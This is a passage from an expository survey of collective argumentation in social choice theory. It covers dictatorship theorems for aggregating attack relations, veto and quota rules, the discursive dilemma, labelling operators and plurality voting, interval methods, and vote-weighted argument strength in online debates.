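Agent 2's framework contains all three attacks of the cycle, but it also contains A→B, so she rejects B and accepts C. No other agent has A→B, so the majority vote keeps the cycle and drops the attack that resolves it. No complete extension contains an argument from an isolated odd cycle, so C is in no extension under any of the six semantics.

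Chen and Endriss prove that with four or more arguments, every unanimous, grounded and independent rule other than a dictatorship has a profile like this one. In their proof, a set of agents is a winning coalition for an attack if the group keeps the attack when exactly those agents hold it. Because the rule is independent, the winning coalitions for each attack determine the whole rule. They assume that the rule preserves acceptability and show in four steps that one agent decides everything.

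1. **Every attack has the same winning coalitions.** Let K be a winning coalition for B→C. Let everyone hold C→D and D→B, and let the members of K also hold A→B and B→C. Everyone accepts C, because non-members see no attack on it and members think that A defeats B. The group keeps C→D and D→B by unanimity, and B→C because K wins. If it dropped A→B, the cycle would be isolated and C would be lost. So it keeps A→B, whose supporters are exactly K, and K wins for that attack as well. Repeating the step with the arguments renamed covers every possible attack.
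2. **The overlap of two winning coalitions wins.** Let K and L be winning coalitions. Let everyone hold D→B, the members of K hold B→C, the members of L hold C→D, and the agents who are in both also hold A→B. Everyone accepts C. The group keeps the three attacks of the cycle, so it must also keep A→B to save C. The supporters of A→B are the agents in both K and L.
3. **Either a coalition or the rest of the group wins.** Let everyone hold C→D. Let the members of K hold A→C and everyone else hold B→C. Everyone accepts D, because each agent thinks that something defeats C. The group keeps C→D, so it must also keep A→C or B→C, which means that K or its complement wins.
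4. **Winning coalitions shrink to one agent.** The whole group wins by unanimity. Divide any winning coalition of two or more agents into two parts, P and Q. By step 3, either P wins or everyone outside P does. If everyone outside P wins, then by step 2 so does the overlap of that set with the original coalition, which is Q. Either way a smaller coalition wins, and repeating the division eventually leaves a single agent.

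That agent is a dictator. A coalition without her cannot win, because its overlap with her is empty and groundedness prevents the empty set from winning. A coalition that includes her must win, because otherwise the agents outside it would win without her.

The table of three agents illustrates step 2. Agents 1 and 2 form a majority, as do agents 2 and 3, so C would survive only if agent 2 alone could win. The agents who agree that an argument has an answer but disagree about which one illustrate step 3. A rule that keeps many attacks has trouble at step 2, and a rule that keeps few has trouble at step 3.

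The 2017 version of Chen and Endriss's paper assumed neutrality for this theorem, whereas step 1 derives it. The later steps apply a general theorem from *Graph Aggregation*, which generalises Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about elections. Under Arrow's theorem, if a rule combines rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking, respects unanimous preferences and decides on each pair of candidates independently, then it must be a dictatorship. For rankings, step 2 follows from transitivity, since a group that prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z, and step 3 follows from completeness, since the group must rank x above y or y above x. Attack relations need be neither transitive nor complete, but requiring the group to keep shared arguments imposes constraints that play the same roles, so a similar result holds for argumentation.

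The theorem covers acceptance in some extension and in every extension, but the proof for acceptance in every stable extension depends on a convention. The isolated cycle leaves the group with no stable extension, so C counts as lost only if acceptance requires at least one stable extension that contains C. The theorem also fails for three arguments under the grounded semantics, where strict majority voting preserves acceptability. If a majority holds B→C and everyone accepts C, each agent in that majority must also hold A→B, so the vote passes both the attack on C and the attack that defends C. Chen and Endriss conjecture that their other minimum sizes cannot be lowered either. For preferred, complete and semi-stable extensions, a program they wrote to enumerate every relevant scenario with four arguments showed that their method of proof does not work below five.

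A dictatorship guarantees that a shared argument is preserved in every profile. Majority voting also does so in many profiles, but the theorem does not establish how often it fails. A group is less likely to lose a shared argument if its members mostly accept it for the same reason than if they accept it for different reasons.

### Vetoes, cycles and experts

Keeping the merged framework free of cycles takes less than a dictator. Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari (2008), in *Aggregation of Attack Relations*, were the first to study the merging of frameworks with the tools of social choice theory, and they focused on this property because an acyclic framework has a single extension under all of Dung's semantics. Their example, as the survey *Collective argumentation* presents it, has three doctors choosing a therapy. Each argument infers a disease from some symptoms and recommends a treatment:

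- a: symptoms x, y and z suggest the first disease.
- b: symptoms x, w and z suggest the second disease.
- c: symptoms x and z suggest the third disease.

Doctor 1 finds symptom y clearer than w and thinks b more specific than c, so she holds a→b and b→c. Doctor 2 finds y and w equally clear and thinks both a and b are more specific than c, so she holds a→c and b→c. Doctor 3 can hardly detect w, so she holds c→b, along with a→c. A majority vote keeps a→c and b→c. If doctors 2 and 3 each have a veto, only a→c remains, because doctor 3 denies b→c. The group accepts a and b in both cases.

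The vetoes make no difference to the treatment here, but they rule out cycles in every profile. The merged framework then contains only attacks that the veto holders share, and removing attacks from a framework without cycles cannot create a cycle. If there are at least two veto holders and a majority is also required, no agent can impose an attack alone. Tohmé and colleagues describe exactly which rules of this kind avoid cycles without a dictator. The whole group must be able to impose an attack, adding members to a winning coalition must not make it lose, no single agent may form a winning coalition, and at least one agent must belong to every winning coalition. The survey calls agents who belong to every winning coalition "hidden dictators", because the group's attacks are always among those they hold.

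Chen and Endriss reach a similar conclusion for neutral and independent rules when there are at least as many arguments as agents. Suppose no agent has a veto, so that for each agent there is a winning coalition without her. We can then take a cycle with as many attacks as agents, assign a different attack to each agent, and have a winning coalition without her hold that attack. Each agent is missing at least one attack, so no agent holds the whole cycle. But every attack has the support of a winning coalition, so the group keeps them all. With three agents and majority voting, this gives the three chains that merge into a cycle.

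With four agents and three arguments, a quota of three prevents cycles without giving any agent a veto. A cycle of three attacks would need at least nine votes, but each agent holds at most two of the attacks, so the four can cast only eight. In general, a quota prevents cycles among m arguments if it exceeds the fraction (m − 1)/m of the agents. A hundred agents debating ten arguments would need a quota of at least 91. Large groups with short debates can therefore prevent cycles without a veto, but only by requiring near-unanimity for every attack, so they will often accept arguments that most of their members think conflict.

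Neutrality is also necessary. Chen and Endriss give an example with two agents and two arguments, in which the group keeps A→B if either agent holds it and B→A only if both do. No cycle can result, even though neither agent can veto A→B. They point out that Tohmé and colleagues had made a similar claim about vetoes without assuming neutrality.

The same threshold and the same vetoes preserve a non-empty grounded extension, which exists exactly when some argument has no attackers. Coherence is weaker than acyclicity, but it is harder to preserve and requires a dictator. A veto holder can remove attacks without creating a cycle, but removing an attack from a coherent framework can isolate a three-cycle, leaving the framework with a preferred extension that is not stable.

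An organisation might prefer to give its members authority only over what they know best. Li proved an impossibility result about such rights, modelled on Amartya Sen's paradox of the Paretian liberal, in which respecting individual rights clashes with respecting unanimous preferences. No rule can give each of at least two agents the right to settle the attacks between at least one pair of arguments while also respecting unanimous opinions, accepting any profile and always producing a framework that has a stable extension.

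Suppose a cardiologist has the right to decide whether argument A attacks argument B, and a pharmacologist has the right to decide whether B attacks C. The cardiologist thinks that A attacks B and C attacks A, while the pharmacologist thinks that B attacks C and C attacks A. Each expert's framework is a chain with a stable extension that contains B, so both accept B. If the group respects both rights and the shared opinion that C attacks A, its framework is a three-cycle, which has no stable extension, and B is no longer accepted. The example does not rely on independence, so dropping that requirement would not solve the problem. The group has to limit the experts' rights or tolerate a framework without a stable extension.

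### Giving up independence

The theorems that require a dictator depend on independence, and Chen and Endriss stress that their results cover only rules that satisfy it. Distance-based merging can guarantee a property if the group considers only frameworks that have it. Otherwise, merging by the sum of the distances gives the majority result and loses C in the example with three agents.

Suppose instead that the group considers only frameworks that accept every argument all its members accept. At least one such framework always exists, because each agent's own framework qualifies. In the example, the majority's cycle has a total distance of 3 from the agents' frameworks, but it rejects C. The closest frameworks that accept C are the three agents' own, each with a total distance of 4. The group therefore accepts A and C but has no settled view of B and D. Support for A→B now affects whether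 the group keeps B→C, which independence forbids.

According to Chen and Endriss, the drawback of distance-based rules is that they are computationally intractable. With ten arguments, voting on each attack takes 90 separate counts, one for each ordered pair of different arguments. A restricted distance-based rule has to find the best of up to 2^90 attack relations, and it cannot treat the pairs one at a time. Researchers have proved that no algorithm can compute some related rules in polynomial time on all inputs unless P = NP. One of these is Kemeny's voting rule, which selects the ranking closest to the voters' rankings.

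However, some rules that violate independence are quick to compute. *Graph Aggregation* describes one such kind, representative-voter rules, which return the framework submitted by the agent who best represents the group, such as the one whose framework is closest to the majority result. The chosen agent varies with the profile, so she is not a dictator. Since the result is always some agent's framework, it has every property that all the agents' frameworks share, including those in the table that otherwise require a dictator. But these rules ignore what the other agents know, and they may have to choose an agent arbitrarily. In the example with C, for instance, all three agents are one edit away from the majority result.

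Without independence, the theorems no longer determine what a rule can preserve, so each rule needs its own analysis. *Argument Aggregation* (Dunne, Marquis and Wooldridge, 2012) studies how hard this is. According to *Collective argumentation*, it represents an aggregation rule as a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates, with one input bit for each agent and possible attack and one output bit for each possible attack. Even testing whether a circuit is anonymous is coNP-complete. Two profiles that contain the same frameworks in a different order but produce different results quickly prove that a rule is not anonymous. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can show for an arbitrary circuit that no such profiles exist. Three agents with four arguments already have 2^36 possible profiles, or nearly 69 billion. The hardness result is about arbitrary circuits, and a short proof is often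 enough for a rule with a simple description.

### Votes on supports

Agents may also disagree about which arguments support one another. Weiwei Chen studied this case in a 2021 paper with the same main title as the survey, *Collective argumentation*. The agents share the arguments and attacks but submit different support relations. Under one reading, deductive support, anyone who accepts an argument must also accept what it supports. Supports can therefore create new conflicts. If A supports B and B attacks C, then A counts as attacking C.

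Some results for supports are more positive than those for attacks, and others are more negative. The unanimity rule, which keeps only the supports that all the agents hold, preserves the acceptability of an argument under preferred semantics. For attacks, this required a dictatorship. The attacks are fixed here, so a vote on supports cannot remove any agent's defences. Removing supports can only remove conflicts, so any set that is admissible for an agent remains admissible for the group.

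Preserving a whole extension is harder. For five or more arguments, Chen proves that a unanimous, grounded, neutral and independent rule that preserves preferred extensions must be a dictatorship. The same holds for stable extensions, although the nomination rule preserves them in the case of attacks. One half of the proof uses a chain of supports from A to B, B to C and C to D, where D and E attack each other and B and C attack themselves. If any link is missing, {A, E} is a preferred extension. When each of three agents accepts a different pair of links, a majority vote accepts all three links, so A counts as attacking E even though it does not for any individual agent.

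The other half shows where the unanimity rule fails. Suppose B attacks C and D, which both attack E. Half the agents think that A supports C, and the other half think that A supports D. Either way, A counts as attacking E, and every agent has the preferred extension {A, B}. The unanimity rule keeps neither support, so the group's extension also includes E, which every agent rejected. Chen proves the same theorem for preferred extensions under necessary support, where an argument can be accepted only if the arguments supporting it are accepted too.

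These proofs share a pattern that is not specific to attacks or supports. *Aggregating Relational Structures* (2019) extends the dictatorship theorem from graphs to relations among more than two items. A joint attack by two arguments on a third is such a relation, so allowing joint attacks does not by itself avoid the dictatorship result.

Voting on attacks may also fail to preserve the reasons for them. In a value-based framework, each argument promotes a value, and an agent disregards an attack if she ranks the target's value above the attacker's. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) proves that, under any voting rule with certain natural properties, the resulting attacks may not be justified by any ranking of the values. Suppose three agents start from a common framework with the cycle A→B→C→A. Agent 1 ranks the values of the arguments in the order A, C, B, from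 highest to lowest, and so keeps only A→B. Agent 2 ranks them B, A, C and keeps only B→C. Agent 3 ranks them C, B, A and keeps only C→A. Each attack has one supporter, so a majority vote drops all three. A ranking that justified this would have to place B above A, C above B and A above C, which is impossible.

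## Pooling verdicts on a shared framework

Jurors who hear the same evidence and objections may still disagree about the verdict. The second approach to collective argumentation deals with such cases by pooling the agents' labellings of a shared framework.

*Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of three detectives on a murder case. Argument i is that they should presume the suspect innocent. Argument s, based on evidence that he was at the crime scene, attacks i. Argument p, based on evidence that he was at a party that day, and s attack each other. The framework has three complete labellings. In the first, p and i are *in* and s is *out*. In the second, s is *in* and the others are *out*. In the third, all three are *undecided*. If one detective submits the first labelling and two submit the second, a majority vote on each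 argument gives the second.

The detectives can disagree only because p and s form a cycle. Without a cycle there would be only one complete labelling, so agents who know the whole framework and label it completely would all submit it. *Collective argumentation* mentions that agents may also disagree because some do not know every argument. A detective who has never heard of the party has no reason to doubt s. Cautious agents may also submit labellings that are merely admissible, leaving open some arguments that they could settle. In a framework without cycles, they may settle fewer arguments than their colleagues but cannot contradict them, because every admissible labelling is part of the only complete one.

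### The discursive dilemma

Judgment aggregation, a branch of social choice theory, studies how groups combine yes-or-no opinions on logically connected statements. *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* (Caminada and Pigozzi, 2011) introduces the field's central problem with the example of three European leaders who must decide whether to nationalise a failing bank. The leaders agree that they should do so if and only if the bank's survival is critical for Europe's financial sector and nationalisation is legal under European law.

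| | Is its survival critical? | Is nationalisation legal? | Bail out the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1 | yes | no | no |
| Leader 2 | no | yes | no |
| Leader 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each leader is consistent, but the majority affirms both conditions and rejects what follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. The leaders could vote only on the two conditions and draw the conclusion from the results, which would commit them to a bailout that only leader 3 wants. Or they could vote only on the conclusion and reject the bailout, but then they couldn't say which condition fails. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) reports an experiment on which such principles people endorse.

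To express the dilemma as a framework, let S be the argument that the bank's survival is critical, L that nationalisation is legal and B that the leaders should bail out the bank. Let S′, L′ and B′ be the arguments for the opposite views. S and S′ attack each other, as do L and L′. Both S′ and L′ attack B, and B attacks B′. Each leader's labelling is complete, but the labelling produced by a majority vote on each argument is not, because it labels B *out* even though both its attackers, S′ and L′, are *out*.

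List and Pettit proved in 2002 that if the statements include at least two basic ones and a suitable compound of them, no rule, including majority voting, can accept every profile of consistent opinions, treat the agents alike, decide each statement by the same method from the votes on that statement alone, and always return a complete and consistent result. In argumentation, a group can avoid this conflict by labeling an argument *undecided*, an option that yes-or-no judgments lack.

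### Verdicts that every member can defend

Caminada and Pigozzi think a group verdict needs to be more than consistent. If leader 1 changes his mind and denies that the bank's survival is critical, the majority's answers become no, yes and no, which are consistent. Leader 3 must then defend a decision he thinks is wrong. Even if he regards his colleagues as equally intelligent and well informed, Caminada and Pigozzi do not think he must change his mind. They want a group verdict that any member can defend without arguing against her own beliefs.

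Two labellings are compatible if no argument is *in* in one and *out* in the other. One labelling is at most as committed as another if every argument it labels *in* or *out* has the same label in the other. The sceptical operator works as follows:

1. Label an argument *in* if every agent labels it *in*, *out* if every agent labels it *out*, and *undecided* otherwise.
2. Look for an argument that is *in* although some attacker is not *out*, or *out* although no attacker is *in*. Relabel it *undecided*, and repeat until no such argument is left.

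The credulous operator has a more generous first step. It labels an argument *in* if at least one agent labels it *in* and nobody labels it *out*, and the reverse for *out*. Its second step is the same. The super-credulous operator adds a third step:

3. Label an undecided argument *in* if all its attackers are *out*, and *out* if some attacker is *in*. Repeat until nothing changes.

Step 2 produces the down-admissible labelling, the most committed admissible labelling that is at most as committed as the result of step 1. The order of the relabellings does not affect it. It is unique because any two admissible labellings whose *in* and *out* labels all match those from step 1 can be combined into a larger admissible one. Step 3 produces the up-complete labelling, the least committed complete labelling that keeps every *in* and *out* label from step 2.

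The operators give three different results for a framework with the attacks a↔b, c↔d, b→e, d→e and e→f. Agent 1 accepts a and rejects b, agent 2 accepts c and rejects d, and each is undecided about everything else. The sceptical operator leaves all six arguments undecided because the agents do not unanimously accept or reject any argument. The credulous operator accepts a and c and rejects b and d. It leaves e undecided although it rejects both of e's attackers, so its result is not complete. The super-credulous operator also accepts e, on which neither agent had an opinion, and rejects f.

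All three operators produce verdicts compatible with every member's labelling. The sceptical group accepts or rejects an argument only if every member does, and its verdict is the most committed admissible labelling that meets this condition. If the members' labellings are complete, so is the sceptical result. The credulous and super-credulous groups may adopt opinions that some members lack, but never ones that a member opposes. Caminada and Pigozzi doubt that a reasonable operator could go further. The most committed labelling compatible with every member is not always unique, and it may accept arguments with no basis in the members' opinions. If a and b attack each other, b attacks itself and every agent is undecided about both, an operator that chose the most committed compatible labelling would accept a.

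The operators that provide these guarantees have the drawback of ignoring how many agents hold each opinion. A hundred agents against one have the same effect as one against one. Under the sceptical operator, a single agent who is undecided about everything can prevent the group from having any opinions. Caminada and Pigozzi illustrate this with a cautious colleague, Martin, and a bolder one, Gabriella, who holds all of Martin's opinions and more. Gabriella can skip a meeting that uses the sceptical operator without affecting the result, as can Martin when the meeting uses the credulous operator.

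### A conclusion that both agents accept

The sceptical operator can also discard an opinion that all the agents share. Let a and b attack each other, let both attack c, and let c attack d. Agent 1 accepts a and d, agent 2 accepts b and d, and both reject c.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | in | out | out | in |
| Agent 2 | out | in | out | in |
| After step 1 | undecided | undecided | out | in |
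| After relabelling c | undecided | undecided | undecided | in |
| After relabelling d | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

After step 1, c is *out* but has no accepted attacker, so it becomes undecided. Then d has an attacker that is not *out*, so d becomes undecided too. The other operators give the same result here because they differ from the sceptical operator in how they treat undecided votes, and neither agent submitted any.

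This goes further than the operators' aim requires, because neither agent would have to argue against her own beliefs if the group accepted d. But the group could not say what defeats c, because agent 1 would point to a and agent 2 to b, and each rejects the other's answer. The operators therefore also require the group's verdict to contain the reasons for everything it accepts, which rules out accepting d.

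Logicians call d a floating conclusion because different arguments support it in different extensions. Caminada and Pigozzi cite the philosopher John Horty, who considers such conclusions less secure than those that rest on a common argument. They also compare the case to a dilemma that Klaus Nehring describes. A court must award damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused harm. Each of three judges denies a different condition, so all three oppose damages, but a majority affirms each condition. Nehring argues that a group may override a unanimous conclusion if its members share responsibility for the decision and their judgments on the separate conditions are independent. If they share an interest in the outcome, the unanimous conclusion should stand.

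The sceptical operator is milder than a majority vote on the conditions because it suspends the shared opinion instead of reversing it. This suits a court that must publish its reasons, but not two business partners who favour the same deal for different reasons, since by abstaining they lose a deal they both want.

### Plurality voting on labels

Awad and colleagues study groups whose members can accept being outvoted. They extend a 2010 paper by Rahwan and Tohmé, *Collective Argument Evaluation as Judgement Aggregation*. Under their rule, argument-wise plurality, each argument gets the label with the most votes. If two labels tie for first place on any argument, the rule returns no result. It gives no agent, argument or label special treatment, and additional votes for a winning label never make it lose. If all the agents submit the same labelling, the rule returns it.

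The rule never accepts two arguments if one attacks the other. Suppose b attacks a and the rule accepts both. Every agent who accepts one of them rejects the other. Since the rule accepts a, more agents accept a than reject it, and those who reject a include everyone who accepts b. So more agents accept a than accept b. By the same reasoning, more agents accept b than accept a, which is a contradiction.

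Plurality voting does not guarantee the other conditions for a complete labelling. Awad and colleagues check whether it helps if the agents may submit only stricter kinds of labelling:

| Condition on the group's labelling | If votes are stable labellings | If votes are complete, preferred or semi-stable labellings |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted argument has no accepted attacker | guaranteed | guaranteed |
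| An accepted argument has no undecided attacker | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| A rejected argument has an accepted attacker | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| An undecided argument has no accepted attacker | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| An undecided argument has an undecided attacker | guaranteed | not guaranteed |

Stable labellings do better only because they contain no undecided arguments, so the group's labelling cannot contain any either. Grounded labellings would satisfy every condition, but only because each framework has just one, so the agents could not disagree.

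The bailout vote violates the third condition, and a small change makes it violate the last. If leader 1 is undecided about the legality of nationalisation instead of denying it, and leader 2 is undecided about whether the bank's survival is critical, both are undecided about the bailout. The group then affirms by two votes to one that nationalisation is legal and that the bank's survival is critical. It rejects both objections to the bailout but is still undecided about the bailout itself.

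Votes can also split three ways, which yes-or-no ballots do not allow. Suppose seven agents label an argument c with two attackers, a and b. Three accept a and therefore reject c. Two are undecided about a, and two reject a but are undecided about b, so all four are undecided about c. By plurality, the group accepts a, with three votes against two for rejecting it and two undecided. It is undecided about c by four votes to three, even though accepting a should lead it to reject c.

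Awad and colleagues also prove four theorems about aggregation rules in general. Each gives a framework for which no rule meets all of the requirements listed:

| Number of agents | Requirements that conflict |
|---|---|
| A multiple of three | Accept every profile; treat agents, arguments and labels alike |
| Even | The same, and always return a complete labelling |
| Even | Accept every profile; treat agents and arguments alike; respect unanimity; always return a complete labelling |
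| A multiple of three | Accept every profile without ties; treat agents and arguments alike; give an argument no label that nobody voted for; always return a complete labelling |

Treating arguments alike here includes independence, applied to labels instead of attacks.

The first two theorems rely on ties. If a third of the agents vote for each label, a rule that treats all agents alike and all labels alike has no basis for choosing one. This is a weak objection to such rules, because a group can break ties by choosing *undecided*, a natural compromise between the other two labels.

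The third theorem does not require the rule to treat labels alike. Its proof uses the attacks a↔b, a→c and b→c from the example with the floating conclusion. Half the agents accept a, the other half accept b, and everyone rejects c. The votes on c would be the same if all the agents submitted identical labellings, so unanimity and independence require the group to reject c. The group must also give a and b the same label, because swapping them only swaps the two halves of the group. It cannot accept both, since they attack each other. If it accepts neither, c has no accepted attacker, so the group has no ground for rejecting it.

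The proof of the fourth theorem uses the votes of the three leaders. S′, L′ and B each have one leader who accepts them and two who reject them, so the rule must give all three the same label. They cannot all be *in*, because S′ attacks B, and they cannot all be *out*, because B would then have no accepted attacker. The only remaining label is *undecided*, which nobody voted for. The sceptical operator gives this answer, and the theorem does not rule it out because the operator allows a label without supporters.

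### Interval methods and a general repair

The operators of Caminada and Pigozzi and plurality voting look like rival designs. Booth, Awad and Rahwan (2014), in *Interval Methods for Judgment Aggregation in Argumentation*, show that their first steps belong to one family. For each argument, count the votes for *in* and for *out*. Let w be the larger number and v the smaller. An interval method has a fixed list of pairs (v, w) that count as decisive. If the pair is on the list, the argument gets the more popular of the two labels, and otherwise it is undecided. With n agents, the pair (0, n) must be on the list, so that the method respects unanimity. The family's main members can be compared for a group of seven:

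| Method | Decisive pairs | 4 in, 1 out, 2 undecided | 3 in, 2 out, 2 undecided | 3 in, 0 out, 4 undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, step 1 | Only (0, n) | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Credulous, step 1 | v = 0 | undecided | undecided | in |
| Majority | w > n/2 | in | undecided | undecided |
| Plurality | w exceeds the number of undecided votes | in | in | undecided |
| In/out winner | All | in | in | in |

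Six requirements single out this family. Four are familiar: anonymity, unanimity, equal treatment of frameworks that differ only in the names of their arguments, and a strong form of independence under which an argument's label depends only on the votes it receives, whatever framework it appears in. The fifth is that the group never labels an argument *in* when more agents voted *out* than *in*, or *out* when more voted *in*. The sixth is that the result be complete when two arguments attack each other, the simplest case of disagreement.

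Booth and colleagues prove that no method for two or more agents can guarantee completeness for all frameworks along with anonymity, unanimity, equal treatment of renamed frameworks and strong independence. The earlier theorems of Awad and colleagues apply only to certain group sizes, which exclude five and seven, for example. Booth and colleagues' theorem covers every group size, but it requires the method to treat an argument in the same way across different frameworks.

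Booth and colleagues doubt that strong independence is reasonable, since the attacks show that the arguments depend on one another. They replace it with directionality, which requires that if no outside argument attacks a set of arguments, the group's labels for that set depend only on the votes on it. Applying the down-admissible and up-complete steps to the result of any interval method yields a complete labelling and preserves anonymity, unanimity and directionality.

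The repair can reverse a majority verdict. When the leaders vote by majority, S and L are *in* and their rivals are *out*, and these labels are justified. B is *out* but has no accepted attacker, so it becomes undecided, and so does B′. The up-complete step then makes B *in* because all its attackers are rejected. The repaired majority rule therefore approves the bailout against the votes of two of the three leaders, the same result as voting on the conditions alone.

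Booth and colleagues prove that a repaired interval method avoids such reversals only if all its decisive pairs have v = 0. A single opponent can then leave the group undecided on an argument in the first step. The condition also ensures that the verdict is compatible with every member's. A group that wants complete verdicts from these methods must therefore either let any one member block a label in the first step or sometimes adopt a label with fewer supporters than its opposite.

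*Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Argumentation in Logic Programming* (2016) mentions that Booth has extended the repaired methods to abstract dialectical frameworks, in which each argument has its own condition for acceptance. It leaves open whether this theory includes judgment aggregation as a special case or is a special case of it.

### Quotas for accepting an argument

Agents may also submit only the sets of arguments they accept, without distinguishing rejected arguments from undecided ones. *Aggregating Alternative Extensions of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2018) studies quota rules for this case, under which the group accepts an argument if at least q of the n agents accept it.

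They break each semantics down into simple requirements of the form "if the group accepts all of these j arguments, it must accept at least one of those k arguments". A result by Grandi and Endriss shows which quotas q preserve such a requirement, and it can be explained by counting votes. If the group violates the requirement, each of the j arguments is left out by at most n − q agents, and each of the k arguments is accepted by at most q − 1. But each of the n agents meets the requirement, so each leaves out at least one of the j arguments or accepts at least one of the k. A violation is therefore impossible if j(n − q) + k(q − 1) < n.

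The three parts of a complete extension lead to different quotas:

- **No conflicts.** The group must not accept both an argument and its attacker, so j = 2 and k = 0. Any quota above n/2 is enough, because any two majorities share a member.
- **Defence.** If the group accepts an argument, it must accept an answer to each attacker, so j = 1 and k is the number of possible answers. If there are two or more, only q = 1 satisfies the inequality.
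- **Completeness.** If the group accepts an answer to each of an argument's m attackers, it must accept the argument, so j = m and k = 1. If m is at least two, only q = n satisfies the inequality.

The leaders' dilemma has the same form. They must not accept S, L and B′ together, so j = 3 and k = 0, and the quota must exceed two thirds, which for three leaders means unanimity.

No quota rule preserves admissibility or completeness in all frameworks, and the framework with the floating conclusion is a counterexample for every quota q. For q of two or more, suppose one agent accepts a and d, q − 1 agents accept b and d, and the rest accept nothing. The group then accepts only d, which no accepted argument defends. For q = 1, if one agent accepts a and d and another accepts b and d, the group accepts a, b and d, although a and b attack each other.

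The nomination rule, which preserved admissibility when agents voted on attacks, fails here because it accepts defenders that attack one another.

Preferred and stable extensions are harder still, because none contains another of the same kind. If a framework has at least two, an even number of agents can split equally between them. A quota above half then gives the overlap of the two sets, and a quota of half or less gives their union. Neither is an extension of the required kind. With an odd number of agents, only majority voting can work. It always works if there are exactly two such extensions, since more than half the agents must submit the same one. With three or more it may fail, as it does for the leaders, whose framework has four stable extensions.

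### Debates in which majorities are safe

These results do not rule out frameworks in which voting always works. Chen and Endriss show that any quota above half preserves complete extensions if no argument has more than one attacker. For admissible sets, it is enough that every argument that attacks another has at most one attacker.

Awad and colleagues prove a similar result for plurality voting without ties. Each argument may have several attackers, as long as at most one of them can be undecided in any complete labelling. The labels of the others are then fixed, so either they determine the argument's label for every agent or its label depends only on the remaining attacker. In the second case, an agent accepts the argument exactly when she rejects that attacker, and is undecided about both or neither, so the winning labels for the two are always compatible. The detectives' framework meets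 the condition on attackers because each argument has only one.

Their second condition concerns what they call issues. Two arguments belong to the same issue if they have the same label in every complete labelling, or if one is always *in* when the other is *out* and vice versa. If each separate part of a framework forms a single issue, plurality voting returns a complete labelling, because an agent's label for one argument in a part determines her labels for the rest of it.

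The leaders' framework narrowly fails both conditions. If L′ did not attack L, nobody could dispute the legality of nationalisation, and B would have only one attacker that could be undecided. If L′ did not attack B, the framework would split into two separate issues.

Other restrictions apply to the voters. According to *Collective argumentation*, Rahwan and Tohmé require that every argument the group rejects have an attacker with a plurality for *in*, and that no argument it accepts have an attacker with a plurality for *in* or *undecided*. These conditions nearly assume the desired result, and a group can check them only after it has voted.

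Bodanza's restrictions are easier to check in advance. The number of agents must be odd, the framework must have only three complete labellings, and the agents must leave as few arguments undecided as possible. The grounded labelling always has more undecided arguments than the other two, so the agents have at most two labellings to choose from, and one of them will win a majority on every argument. The framework with the floating conclusion qualifies, so a third agent who sides with either of the other two ensures that the group accepts d. The leaders' framework does not qualify because it has nine complete labellings, three for the dispute about the bank's importance times three for the dispute about the law.

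## Voting on arguments and selecting representative viewpoints

The methods for pooling verdicts expect each agent to label every argument in a way that respects the attacks. People in large online discussions rarely do this. They read some of the comments, approve the ones they like and leave. Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, illustrate the problem with votes from an online discussion of electoral reform in Canada. They picked out eight comments:

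- f1: under proportional representation, opinions are too divided and nothing gets done.
- f2: the first-past-the-post system gives more stable government.
- p1: a party's share of seats should reflect its share of the vote.
- p2: proportional representation reduces partisanship and makes parties cooperate.
- p3: proportional representation prevents wild swings in policy.
- s1: the single transferable vote, unlike the mixed-member system, does not enshrine parties.
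- s2: it is simple to name a favourite candidate and some alternatives.
- m1: the mixed-member system is simpler than the single transferable vote, so the public is more likely to support it.

They then added the attacks by hand. In the resulting framework, f1 rules out p1 and p2, f2 rules out p3, and m1 rules out s1 and s2. There are eight preferred extensions, one for each way of settling these three conflicts.

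Of the 187 ballots, 87 contain only one comment. The most common ballot, cast 33 times, contains only p1, which is not an admissible set because f1 attacks p1 and only p2 defends it. Another 21 ballots combine comments that no preferred extension contains together. Seven voters approved f2, p1, p2 and p3, although f2 and p3 conflict. Some of them may see no conflict between these two comments, since a person can believe that the present system gives stable governments and that another would give steadier policies. A method for debates like this one has to accept partial and inconsistent votes and still produce a sensible result.

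### Votes as initial strengths

Leite and Martins let participants vote for or against each argument, then turn the votes into a strength between 0 and 1. In *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks* (2013), Eğilmez, Martins and Leite argue that such a system needs to give every debate exactly one outcome if the public is to use it, because people who put effort into a debate will not be satisfied with several incompatible answers. They also argue that a small change in the votes should cause only a small change in the outcome, so that users can follow the debate and trolls cannot easily overturn it.

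The calculation has two steps. An argument with v⁺ votes for it and v⁻ against it has the social support

support = v⁺ / (v⁺ + v⁻ + ε),

where ε is a small positive constant. Each attacker then reduces this support in proportion to its own strength. If b₁ to bₙ are the attackers of a, then

strength(a) = support(a) × (1 − strength(b₁)) × … × (1 − strength(bₙ)).

Suppose argument a has 75 votes for and 25 against, and its only attacker, b, has 10 for and 10 against. Ignoring ε, their supports are 0.75 and 0.5. If nothing attacks b, its strength is also 0.5, and the strength of a is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If a new argument c with support 0.8 attacks b, then b falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and a recovers to 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. An argument can regain strength through a defence, as in Dung's model, but its strength can never exceed its support.

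Leite and Martins generalize this product formula by allowing other operations for combining attackers and reducing support, and prove that a solution always exists if the operations are continuous and meet a few other conditions. *Social Argumentation Systems* (Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many systems that combine votes with replies. Some also count supporting replies, and some rate qualities such as relevance or objectivity separately from acceptance. According to the survey, the choice between them depends on which principles an application needs, since a principle that is desirable in one may be undesirable in another.

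### Cycles and competing solutions

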